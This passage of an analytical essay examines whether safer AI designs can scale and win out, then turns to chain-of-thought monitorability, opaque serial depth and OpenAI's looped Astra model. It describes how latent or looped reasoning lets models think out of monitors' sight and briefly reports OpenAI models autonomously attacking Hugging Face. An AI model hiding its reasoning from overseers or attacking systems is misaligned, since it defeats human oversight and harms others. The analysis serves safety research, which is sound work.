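P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of loss before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a catastrophe would require many coordinated underestimates of harm. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem does not give values for R or C.

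Scientist AI contains some human structure, such as the distinction between facts and claims. This is quite unlike building in knowledge of chess, so Sutton's warning applies only weakly. The rule against rewarding consequences may be a bigger handicap, because it excludes training an agent on whether its actions succeed in the world. Scientist AI would have to make up for whatever its rivals gain from such training.

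### Cognitive emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, relies much more heavily on human structure. Conjecture wanted systems whose limits people can predict, which it saw as an easier goal than a fully aligned general intelligence. It proposed building an AI from components, using language models sparingly and training them for specific, predictable tasks. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* describes a successful system as "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

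Having people divide a task among learned components is close to what the losing side in computer chess wanted, and the premise that safer designs scale worse is most convincing for this approach. More computation could still improve the components, but it does not improve the way people divide the task. Language models might eventually do the dividing, but someone would then have to check that people could still follow how the system worked. Otherwise, it would lose the predictability that justified the approach.

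One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* complained that the proposal was completely disconnected from other work on AI and AI safety. That disconnection could also make it harder to scale. A concept module can be added to almost any transformer and benefit when transformers improve, but a system with its own architecture may have to reproduce many of those improvements. Conjecture shared few technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI, so outsiders have little to test.

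### What would count as scaling

For Scientist AI, researchers could start with problems small enough to compute the posterior exactly, train Predictors of several sizes, and measure how fast the error falls as size increases. They could then compare the Predictor with a language model trained on the same text with the same amount of compute, using questions about events whose outcomes neither had seen. If the Predictor needed only a little more compute to match the language model, or if the gap shrank with scale, that would be good evidence that the design scales. As a guardrail, the Predictor would also need to make fewer mistakes than the language model on harmful plans that another AI had tried to disguise.

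Cognitive emulation needs a different experiment, because human design work may be what limits it. Researchers could hold the hours of design work fixed, give the components more computation, and test the system on tasks that the designers had not prepared for. If performance levelled off while an ordinary model kept improving, the human-designed structure would be the bottleneck. Besides scoring better, the system would have to stay within limits on its abilities that the designers had stated in advance, even as it grew.

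### The sweet lesson

In the "sweet lesson" (2025), Jesse Hoogland similarly argues that all solutions to AI safety should improve with computation. Besides debate and Scientist AI, Hoogland points to work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, on algorithms that explain a model's behaviour piece by piece. Each algorithm would have a computing budget and a measure of which behaviours matter most, so a larger budget should give a fuller explanation.

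Hoogland divides the work between theory and experiment. Theorists ask whether a method would be safe if it had unlimited computation, data or whatever else it needs. Experimenters check whether real systems come close enough to the conditions the theory assumes, for example whether training has converged.

This accepts Sutton's premise that methods which depend on a fixed amount of human effort will fall behind. The premise leaves open whether safety actors can choose a paradigm, because several designs could meet the sweet lesson's requirement. Debate between language models might meet it, and so might a Scientist AI that replaced them. The argument that safety actors cannot choose also requires that one design use computation so much better than the others that they cannot compete. Hoogland's essay mostly gives advice on adapting, but its reasoning is compatible with steering towards any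 safer design that also scales.

Improving with computation is not enough, however, because a safety method also has to keep up with the system it oversees. Suppose an agent searches for harmful plans that its guardrail wrongly rates as safe. If ten times the computation lets the agent examine ten times as many plans, the guardrail's error rate must fall by 90 percent to keep the expected number of mistakes constant. If it fell only as fast as the removable error of Jha and colleagues' language models, it would drop by about 30 percent. A guardrail's mistakes may fall faster than that, and a well-trained agent should not be searching for them, but a method can satisfy the sweet lesson and still fall behind the system it oversees.

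### No demonstration at the frontier

As of late 2026, nobody has shown that any of these proposals scales to the frontier. Steerling, the largest model among them, was trained with about 7.6 × 10^22 operations, hundreds of times fewer than the largest language models of 2024. Weight-sparse models are still tiny. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting text into facts and claims must achieve, but they have not yet given a complete algorithm for it.

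This is a strong reason not to count on any of these designs being ready within a few years. It is much weaker evidence that safer designs must scale worse, because a design that nobody has trained at scale has not been shown to fail at scale. The measured penalties also range from perhaps a few percent to a thousandfold, so no single scaling penalty applies to all safer designs.

A design can also be useful for safety without competing with frontier models. Gao and colleagues trained small sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed a sparse model's representation of a quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other kind of mark. They suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow subject, such as deception,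 which would take far less computation than trying to explain everything a frontier model does.

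## Whether the order in which methods are explored matters

The first reply to the strategic argument is that the transformer owes part of its lead to the years thousands of engineers have spent improving it. By contrast, nobody has trained Scientist AI or a weight-sparse model at the frontier. Several methods may be scalable, and early work, suitable chips and careful tuning help determine which one developers scale first. If so, a safety actor could influence which paradigm prevails by getting a safer one funded and tuned early.

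### How an early lead could last

Suppose several methods would keep improving with more computation, but one gets ahead for a reason unrelated to its long-run potential, such as suiting the chips on sale that year. Its early results attract researchers, who find better settings and write faster software for it. Chip designers optimise for the operations it uses, students learn it, and companies build products on it. The method is then better than its neglected rivals, so the next researcher has even more reason to choose it.

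Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, take this account from economists who study how early accidents constrain later choices. One of their examples is the nuclear industry, which settled on a light-water reactor because of early military demand, although the design was less suitable for civilian use. They also describe a collective problem. A researcher who keeps working on an alternative bears the burden, while the whole field benefits if the dominant method later disappoints. Each researcher therefore has a strong incentive to work on the dominant method, even if everyone would be better off with more variety.

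A rough calculation shows how large such a lead might be. Suppose two methods are equally good in principle, and a year of concentrated engineering makes a method r times as efficient. If only one of them gets this attention for t years, the other ends up with a compute penalty of r^t. When budgets grow g-fold a year, the lag formula puts the neglected method behind by

t · ln r / ln g years.

With an illustrative r of 1.5 and budgets that grow fourfold a year, each year of neglect delays a method by about three and a half months. After three years, the penalty is a factor of 3.4 and the delay is ten and a half months. A developer who then compared the two methods would measure a real disadvantage and might wrongly conclude that the neglected method is inherently worse.

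How long the leading method stays ahead depends on how much work the neglected method gets and how quickly that work improves it. If the first improvements to any method are the easiest, or if much of the engineering carries over from the leading method, the neglected method catches up quickly once people work on it. If each year of work improves a method as much as the year before, and effort always goes to the leading method, the gap keeps growing.

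### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) named one source of early leads. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her oldest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, which in theory could have run any program. Babbage never built it, partly because he struggled to make the components precisely enough. About a century later, engineers rediscovered its main ideas, such as memory and conditional branching, when they had the electronics to show that these ideas worked.

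Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, which calculates how to change each connection in a network to reduce the network's error, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with deep convolutional networks. But deep networks were widely accepted only about three decades later, and Hooker attributes this delay largely to the processors of the time. Training a network requires multiplying huge tables of numbers, and ordinary processors had to move this data through a single channel to memory.

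Graphics processors, designed for video games and animation, do many simple operations at once. In the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team solved the same problem with two cores and four graphics processors.

Software may also have contributed to symbolic AI's long popularity. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages that were well suited to logic and expert systems but cumbersome for neural networks.

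Hooker's most recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects and the relationships between parts better than convolution does. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but performs far worse on AI chips built for multiplying tables of numbers. A poor result on those chips is therefore weak evidence of how capsule networks would do on hardware that suited them. Weight-sparse models have a similar problem. Developing suitable chips would be expensive, because in 2020 a new generation of chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. A chip also has to stay useful for more than three years to pay for itself, so manufacturers prefer to optimise for models that already have customers.

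### Whether research has narrowed

If early leads reinforce themselves, research should become more concentrated as one method pulls ahead. Klinger and colleagues tested this on AI papers posted to a preprint server up to August 2020. They used software to sort the papers by topic, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from 2017. It declined in a few of their checks, but their main finding is that AI research stopped becoming more varied, which is a weaker result than the narrowing suggested by the paper's title.

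Random samples of papers involving companies were less diverse than samples of other papers on every measure. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. When Klinger and colleagues adjusted for how much each organisation published, companies were less diverse than the rest by a statistically significant margin in only five of 18 estimates. The least diverse organisations included Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as well as Google and Microsoft.

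Two newer studies cover computer science as a whole. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million abstracts published between 1990 and 2025. They measured how concentrated keyword use was with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if all keywords are equally common and approaches one if a few account for nearly all use. The coefficient stayed around 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer appeared, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Researchers changed subfield about 919,000 times over the whole period, and 54 percent of those moves were into AI.

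*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers. Between 2015 and 2025, computer science papers grew more alike at an almost constant rate, while the similarity among physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. Bekkerman and colleagues think computer science papers grew more alike because the field converged on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. The trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

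The studies disagree about timing, presumably because they measure different things. Some of the change in computer science would have appeared even if AI research had stayed as varied as before, because AI makes up a growing share of the field and two AI papers probably share more words than an AI paper and one on operating systems. According to Lu and colleagues, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to over 55 percent in 2025.

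This is good evidence that attention has become more concentrated, but it does little to show that researchers have chosen the wrong method, because they should gather around a method if it is the best one. Lu and colleagues argue that concentration uses up the variety that the next breakthrough must come from. They count each distinct noun that appears regularly in abstracts as an idea, and find that the number of active ideas drops after each breakthrough, more steeply after the transformer than after AlexNet. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and by the same count AI has produced more new ideas than other fields. None of the three studies measures computation, and researchers could publish thousands of papers on alternatives without anybody scaling one up.

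### The image generators that people stopped scaling

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the most specific example of a scalable method that may have lost out to others for lack of effort. The forum writer who blames their decline on a few people changing jobs says that BigGAN, one of the largest, became more stable as its developers added data, up to 300 million images, and that nobody fitted a scaling law that showed it levelling off. Then its lead developer moved to other work, and another group ran into problems unrelated to the method's limits. He says papers now describe GANs as too unstable to train at scale, usually without relevant evidence.

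Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Adobe and the Korean university POSTECH tried again in 2023. They found that simply enlarging StyleGAN, a popular earlier design, quickly made training unstable, so the field's low opinion of GANs had some basis. But GigaGAN, a redesigned network with a billion parameters, trained successfully on a huge collection of captioned images. It produced a picture in 0.13 seconds, much faster than the diffusion models of the time, which refined each picture over many steps.

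GigaGAN supports the claim that GANs had not reached their limit. It doesn't show that GANs would have beaten diffusion models given equal effort, and it did not make them popular again. The forum writer more usefully observed that nearly every kind of image generator worked well once it had enough data and computation. He could not tell the pictures of a leading diffusion model from those of a leading transformer that generated images piece by piece. Another forum member objected that researchers may have needed clever ideas to keep each method improving.

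If the forum writer is right, who happens to work on each method can decide which of several good methods wins. In that case, if one of them had been safer and its supporters had persisted, it could have won with little loss in quality.

### A billion dollars for another approach

The largest current test of a different approach is Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start it. LeCun considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI is building world models, which learn how physical surroundings behave and, LeCun says, let an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

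Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI has $1.03 billion in funding. This counts against the strongest version of lock-in, in which nobody will fund an alternative. But O'Brien reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to the leading chatbot developers, more than a thousand times as much. If AMI succeeds, it will show that a latecomer can overcome a very large disadvantage in engineering and funding, but if it fails, people could still argue that world models needed more money.

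There is no result yet. An AMI vice-president said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

Even successfully developing a different paradigm might not improve safety. LeCun chose world models because he expects them to be more capable, and critics doubt that his plan for giving them safe motivations would work. By exploring more paradigms, researchers could find one that scales better than language models and is harder to align.

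### Why lost ideas tend to come back

Researchers often rediscover neglected ideas. Backpropagation had to be invented three times, and the forum writer on GANs points to a possible forerunner from about 30 years ago and a 2009 blog post, both well before the version that caught on in 2014. Someone who keeps an idea quiet, or publishes it first, in the hope of changing the course of AI can expect others to find it too.

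However, the early inventions achieved little, because nobody could yet scale them. Steering may therefore depend less on who thinks of a design than on who has the chips, software and money to develop it. A safety actor with a promising design would do better to pay for tuning and large training runs than to worry about credit. Rediscovery can also be slow, as it was for Babbage's work.

A stronger objection is that if a much better paradigm existed, someone would already have found it, given how much money it would make. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, raises this objection and tries to answer it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with huge profit potential, with exceptions including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also thinks that the human cortex runs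 a fairly uniform learning algorithm more powerful than anything in a language model, and that researchers have yet to work it out.

Suitcase wheels are a weak analogy for an algorithm that may need vast computation to test. The history of neural networks answers the objection better, since most of the components were available for decades before AI researchers took them seriously. AI now has far more researchers and money, so a neglected paradigm should be easier to find than it was in 1990. But Scott Alexander claims that laboratories avoid new paradigms while scaling still works, which, if true, would explain how a good one could go unexplored.

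Byrnes expects a new paradigm to arrive abruptly. He guesses that once it does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take at most 30 more person-years of research. Another researcher replied that weaker versions would appear first, perhaps in combination with language models, and would need enormous computing clusters. On that view, someone would use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. The order of discovery matters more if Byrnes is right, because people working on safety would have almost no time to adapt once the new paradigm was visible, whereas on his critic's view they could wait until they saw which paradigm was coming.

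### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do research might explore neglected methods so fast that early leads disappear. In the earlier calculation, a method that started late needed three years of engineering to catch up. If AI researchers worked ten times as fast, they could do that engineering in under four months.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that automates the design of language-model architectures. Language models propose a design, write the code, train a small version and analyse the results before proposing another. The system ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs that beat the previous best in tests at 340 million parameters. The team then trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters. The best scored 0.97 percentage points higher on average than DeltaNet, the design the search started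 from. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of a thousand GPUs could supply in less than a day.

But ASI-ARCH explored only one family of designs, linear attention, which replaces the transformer's attention with a cheaper operation. About half of its ideas came from a knowledge base drawn from roughly 100 human papers, and only 10 percent were original. In the 105 best designs, which mostly recombined familiar parts, just 7 percent of the ideas were original. The system also stopped any training run that was more than twice as slow as DeltaNet. This saved computing time, but a design that needed different hardware would not have been tested fairly, so an automated search can reproduce the hardware lottery.

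Automation will probably erase leads from tuning much sooner than leads from hardware, because chips take years to design and manufacture. It is harder to judge how soon it will erase leads between whole paradigms. The main search used OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may search more widely. In a later test by Xu and colleagues, a knowledge base compiled by an AI system worked about as well as one compiled by people.

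Cheap automated research could also help steering, because a small team with a safer design could use AI agents to do the kind of tuning that large laboratories have done for the transformer. ASI-ARCH scores each design on its loss, its benchmark results and a language model's rating of qualities such as elegance and novelty. A team concerned with safety could add a measure of how easy the design is to interpret. If that measure has flaws, though, a search through thousands of designs is likely to find some that score well without being easy to interpret.

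### A delay or a different winner

Hooker's examples are good evidence that tools can delay a method by decades. But neural networks eventually won once cheap parallel computation arrived, as Sutton would have predicted, so these cases cannot show whether tools ever permanently change which method wins in AI. A scalable method that nobody developed would leave no record of what it could have done. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

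Permanent lock-in may be less likely in AI than in nuclear power. A laboratory can train a new model in months, whereas a power station runs for decades. The habits, software and chips built around a paradigm change more slowly than the models, but even these changed within about ten years when deep learning became the dominant approach.

For safety, a delay could be enough if it keeps the safer paradigm ahead until the first dangerous systems appear. But a safer design that stays ahead for only two years protects people for only those two years, unless someone uses the time to make its successor safe too.

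### Solving motivation first

Byrnes wants to change the order in which researchers solve two problems within one paradigm. He directed his argument at Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher whose work spans AI and neuroscience. Both expect the most powerful AI to use something like the cortex's learning algorithm rather than a language model. George compares today's language-model companies to airship makers and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers.

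George wants to find out exactly how the cortical algorithm works. Byrnes wants researchers to find a reliable way to give an AI that uses it docile or kind motivations before they work out how it learns about the world. He argues that basic human drives, such as hunger and the wish for company, come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so studying the cortex would make AI more capable while contributing almost nothing to alignment.

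Byrnes disagrees with people who expect good motivations to come with intelligence, since high-functioning sociopaths are intelligent without being kind. He also disagrees with those who think engineers can simply leave motivations out, because he thinks an AI able to develop new science or run a factory would have to want to do those things. His first argument is strong, but the second is less decisive because Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to leave motivations out.

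Byrnes's order is hard to follow in practice because it requires restraint from people who could become famous by ignoring it. Even if one researcher holds back a result, someone else may rediscover and publish it. But if most of the field is working on language models, relatively few people are looking for the cortical algorithm, and each of their decisions matters more. The concentration of research that worries Lu and colleagues may therefore be giving this kind of safety work more time.

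### Making the fastest path safer

A second proposal does not require anyone to slow down. It comes from a 2019 discussion of the views of Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the inner workings of neural networks. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), summarised Olah's thinking and then answered readers' comments.

Olah hoped that researchers would move from trial and error to deliberate design, using an understanding of why a model works to build a better one. One reader worried that better understanding would also speed up dangerous AI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* accepts that it probably would, and says the main question is whether deliberate design can beat automated network design. If it can, AI progresses faster, but by a route that makes alignment easier. If it can't, understanding still helps people check models for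 faults without speeding up progress.

In the comments, Hubinger described many possible paths to AGI, some shorter than others and some more alignable, with transparency research opening up more. He wrote that it is a win "if you can make the fastest path available to us a safer one", even if developers then take that path without regard to safety. This is consistent with the premise that competition determines the winner regardless of anyone's preferences, because the research changes which options are available.

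Olah was more cautious about deliberate design. He replied that existing machine learning and automated architecture search were "formidable competitors", and that deliberate design would need a lot of progress to compete seriously with them. As an example, he said his team had found a cluster of neurons that detected three-dimensional curvature in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, which suggested that adding neurons there might help the network recognize shape. Meanwhile, somebody else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

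Automated search has become more powerful since then. The methods Olah had in mind chose among options that people had specified in advance, while ASI-ARCH writes its own designs. It also compares closely related designs to work out which change helped, then uses the answer in its next proposal. This is a little of what Olah wanted from human researchers. But it explains which designs score well and reveals very little about what a trained model has learned. Hubinger's proposal can work only if understanding what a model has learned also helps make models better. Leading researchers told Olah in 2018 that they would care about interpretability if it gave them practical ways to improve their models.

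## What developers do when scalable designs differ in transparency

If several designs scale about equally well, developers can choose among them for other reasons, such as how easy they are to oversee. The controlled comparisons give some support to this second reply to the strategic argument, since most modern designs needed amounts of computation within about a factor of two of one another. But developers who have this choice may never use it for safety. In the histories of chess, speech and vision, nobody had to choose between a more transparent design and a more efficient one. Developers of language models now do, because a model can do its long reasoning either in text that people can read or in internal numbers that they can't.

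### Why a transformer has to write its reasoning down

A transformer writes one token at a time. It chooses each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on what lower layers have worked out. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the stack allows must therefore go through the written text, which researchers call the chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this text to the working someone jots down during a hard maths problem.

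In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, saw an opportunity for safety in models' written reasoning. People or other models can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledged that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last, so they asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

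Chains of thought have already proved useful to investigators. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford, policy director at a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, 2026).

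The argument applies to long chains of successive steps, not to difficult work in general. A transformer does a huge amount of calculation in parallel during a single pass, none of which has to appear in the text. But some problems seem to need many steps in sequence. According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), complexity theorists widely believe that shallow computation can't solve certain problems, including a standard form of planning, even with a great deal of parallel hardware. A transformer would struggle to do much planning of that kind without writing some of it down.

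### Counting the steps that nobody can read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantified this argument with opaque serial depth, the longest run of sequential computation a model can perform without passing through something humans can read. To calculate it, they break the network into operations on at most two numbers, mark the readable points, and find the longest path between them. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

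For Gemma 3, a family of Google models with openly available weights, the count ranges from 4,490 steps in the smallest model to 11,662 in the largest. These are upper limits, since there may be a shorter way to compute the same thing. The count barely depends on the length of the text, and doubling the text adds only 20 steps in the largest model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of basic operations and give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

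depth ≈ L × (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers make up a token's internal state, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. If an imaginary model has 60 layers and 8,192 (2^13) numbers per token, and the text is 131,072 (2^17) tokens long, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, so the depth is 5,160.

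Because a looped model reuses its layers before writing anything, its depth is that of one loop multiplied by the number of loops. If a model does its reasoning entirely in internal numbers and feeds those back in place of words, its depth is that of one pass multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. With the same 60 layers, this gives:

| Design | Longest unreadable run |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, used once | 5,160 steps |
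| 120 layers, used once | 10,320 steps |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 10,320 steps |
| 60 layers, looped 32 times | 165,120 steps |
| 60 layers, 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 5,160,000 steps |

The standard 60-layer model can also take about five million sequential steps by writing a thousand tokens of reasoning. But it has to produce a readable token every 5,160 steps, while the latent reasoner produces none until it has finished.

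By this measure, a model looped twice is no more opaque than an ordinary model with twice the layers. Looping matters more because it makes depth easy to increase. To make an ordinary transformer 32 times as deep, an engineer has to build and train an enormous stack of layers, but with a looped model, the engineer may only need to change a setting.

Other popular designs also raise or lower the depth. Recurrent layers, which made the hybrid model in Merrill and colleagues' experiments more efficient than a pure transformer, pass information along the text without putting it into words. Sheffield and colleagues find that Kimi-K3, a large open model with such layers, has much more depth per layer than standard transformers, which they consider somewhat concerning. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, seem to reduce depth. Using the same automatic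 method for both, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for one with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The comparison is rough because the two models also differed in number of layers and length of text. Developers adopted mixtures of experts to save computation and apparently gained a little transparency as a side effect.

### A test on DiffusionGemma

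DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text and then revises it up to 48 times. Between rounds it passes along the current draft and, for each position, a list of internal numbers that blends the candidate words. Whether the model is opaque depends on whether people can interpret those numbers.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many steps the model can take without producing anything people can read. If the numbers are unreadable, it can take up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times as many as the ordinary Gemma 4 model it derives from. If they are readable, it can take up to 23,571, or 1.1 times as many. The larger figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce it to about a third.

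The team tested which figure was closer to the truth by replacing the numbers at each position with a shortlist of probable words. The model scored as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science when the shortlist held only the eight most probable words, or only those with a probability above 3 percent. So whatever else the numbers contained was unnecessary, at least for those tests.

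Engels and colleagues then looked at the shortlisted words in answers to 800 real user prompts. Most of the words that passed the probability threshold were the word the model finally chose, a word close to it in meaning, or a word that ended up nearby. The fixed shortlist of eight contained many words that made no obvious sense. The researchers think this is because the model is often almost certain of its first choice, so the other seven are more or less arbitrary.

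A monitor reading DiffusionGemma's output also did about as well as one reading Gemma 4's. But DiffusionGemma's steps to an answer are harder to follow, because any word in the block can change in any round and later words can influence earlier ones. A reader may understand every draft and still not know why the model changed one into the next.

Two models in the same family could differ more than twentyfold in opaque depth depending on how they pass information between rounds, so a safety actor may be able to get much of the benefit by changing a small part of a design instead of opposing all of it. Engels and colleagues warn that future models may not be as easy to read. DiffusionGemma's design pulls its internal numbers towards the ones that stand for words. A model without this feature, or one with far more reinforcement learning on final answers, might use its internal numbers in ways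 nobody could translate.

### The pull towards deeper models

Reasoning in text is slow because the model has to compress its internal state into one token, then start again from the first layer. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, call this sub-optimal. They point out that frontier models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 had six years earlier, while laboratories have increased how much reasoning models do when used about ten-thousandfold. In their experiments, greater computational depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at 10^20 operations, and they project a 3.1-fold gain at 10^26.

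If budgets grow fourfold a year, then by the lag formula a developer who refused the extra depth would fall four months behind at the smaller scale and nearly ten months behind at the larger one. The second figure is an extrapolation across a millionfold increase in computation. The experiments of Chen and colleagues gave similar savings, but Vegesna worked on those too, so the two results aren't independent.

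The benefit of looping is less clear. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Yet in Chen and colleagues' experiments, recursion alone required slightly more computation than separate layers. The two results may not conflict, because looping also saves memory, and a model that stores fewer parameters can make better use of a chip. A forum commenter who read the paper on Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, put its speed advantage at about 30 percent and attributed all of it to memory.

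Kahn mentions a second commercial motive for latent reasoning, which is to stop rivals from training cheaper models on a leading model's written reasoning. This seems a weak reason, though, since a company can withhold the written reasoning from customers and still read it itself.

It is unclear how far these incentives go. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, includes a language model's summary of the published research. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest, uses two. Competition would push developers only towards somewhat deeper models if a few loops are best at scale, but much further if hundreds work at the frontier.

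### What OpenAI did with Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved its forthcoming model with a technique that would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was reportedly recurrent depth, or looping, in part of the network. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, said it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

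Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI also said it had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. This calmed some of the critics. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, pointed out that looping doesn't stop a model from writing its reasoning. He said looping adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model might also need fewer written steps.

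Greenblatt asked whether the model would perform better with more loops, and whether the new design made it much more natural to increase depth in the next training run. Even if the depth is low today, OpenAI could increase it later, perhaps after a small amount of extra training. Others worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might".

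OpenAI then published its test results. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, which reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability here means how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions in overall alignment evaluations.

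A factor of two may therefore be less reassuring than it sounds. The forum post on Astra cites earlier research in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. If that relation held exactly, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long (2^(ln 2/ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2). The comparison had several confounders, and looping the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. But another forum writer, who tested models with their written reasoning switched off, found that Astra could do tasks about seven times as long as GPT-4 and about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model.

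Sheffield and colleagues think the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that greater depth could have contributed a good deal. Pachocki had already said that the trend was negative "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly supports this. It reports that models reason better without writing when the underlying model has a lower perplexity (the loss expressed on another scale). Some architectural changes had the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make a model better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

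This creates a problem for the second reply even without looping. Scaling laws predict that more computation will lower loss. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues from several sources that lower loss consistently improves reasoning without text. If so, a developer who keeps the standard transformer and rejects every form of recursion will still lose transparency as the model grows, though more slowly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

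Astra is mixed evidence on whether developers' preferences matter. OpenAI seems to have adopted recursion, the more efficient design, but limited how much it used, partly to keep the model's reasoning readable. Outsiders can't tell how much performance OpenAI gave up, if any, because a few loops may have been the most efficient choice anyway.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI has made the most public statements on the subject. Its safety overview for Astra calls preserving the monitorability of chains of thought a core goal of its research. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy and release many of the company's monitorability tests for others to use. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also reaffirmed a commitment not to put direct optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of its frontier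 reasoning models, that is, not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there.

These commitments restrict how OpenAI trains the text and state an aim, but they don't rule out any architecture. The 2025 paper didn't bind the companies whose employees signed it, either. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and Pachocki co-wrote it. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI turns that report into a filing to the AI Office, the European Union's regulator. Officials then learn what a company has chosen, but the filing doesn't require the company to make a particular choice.

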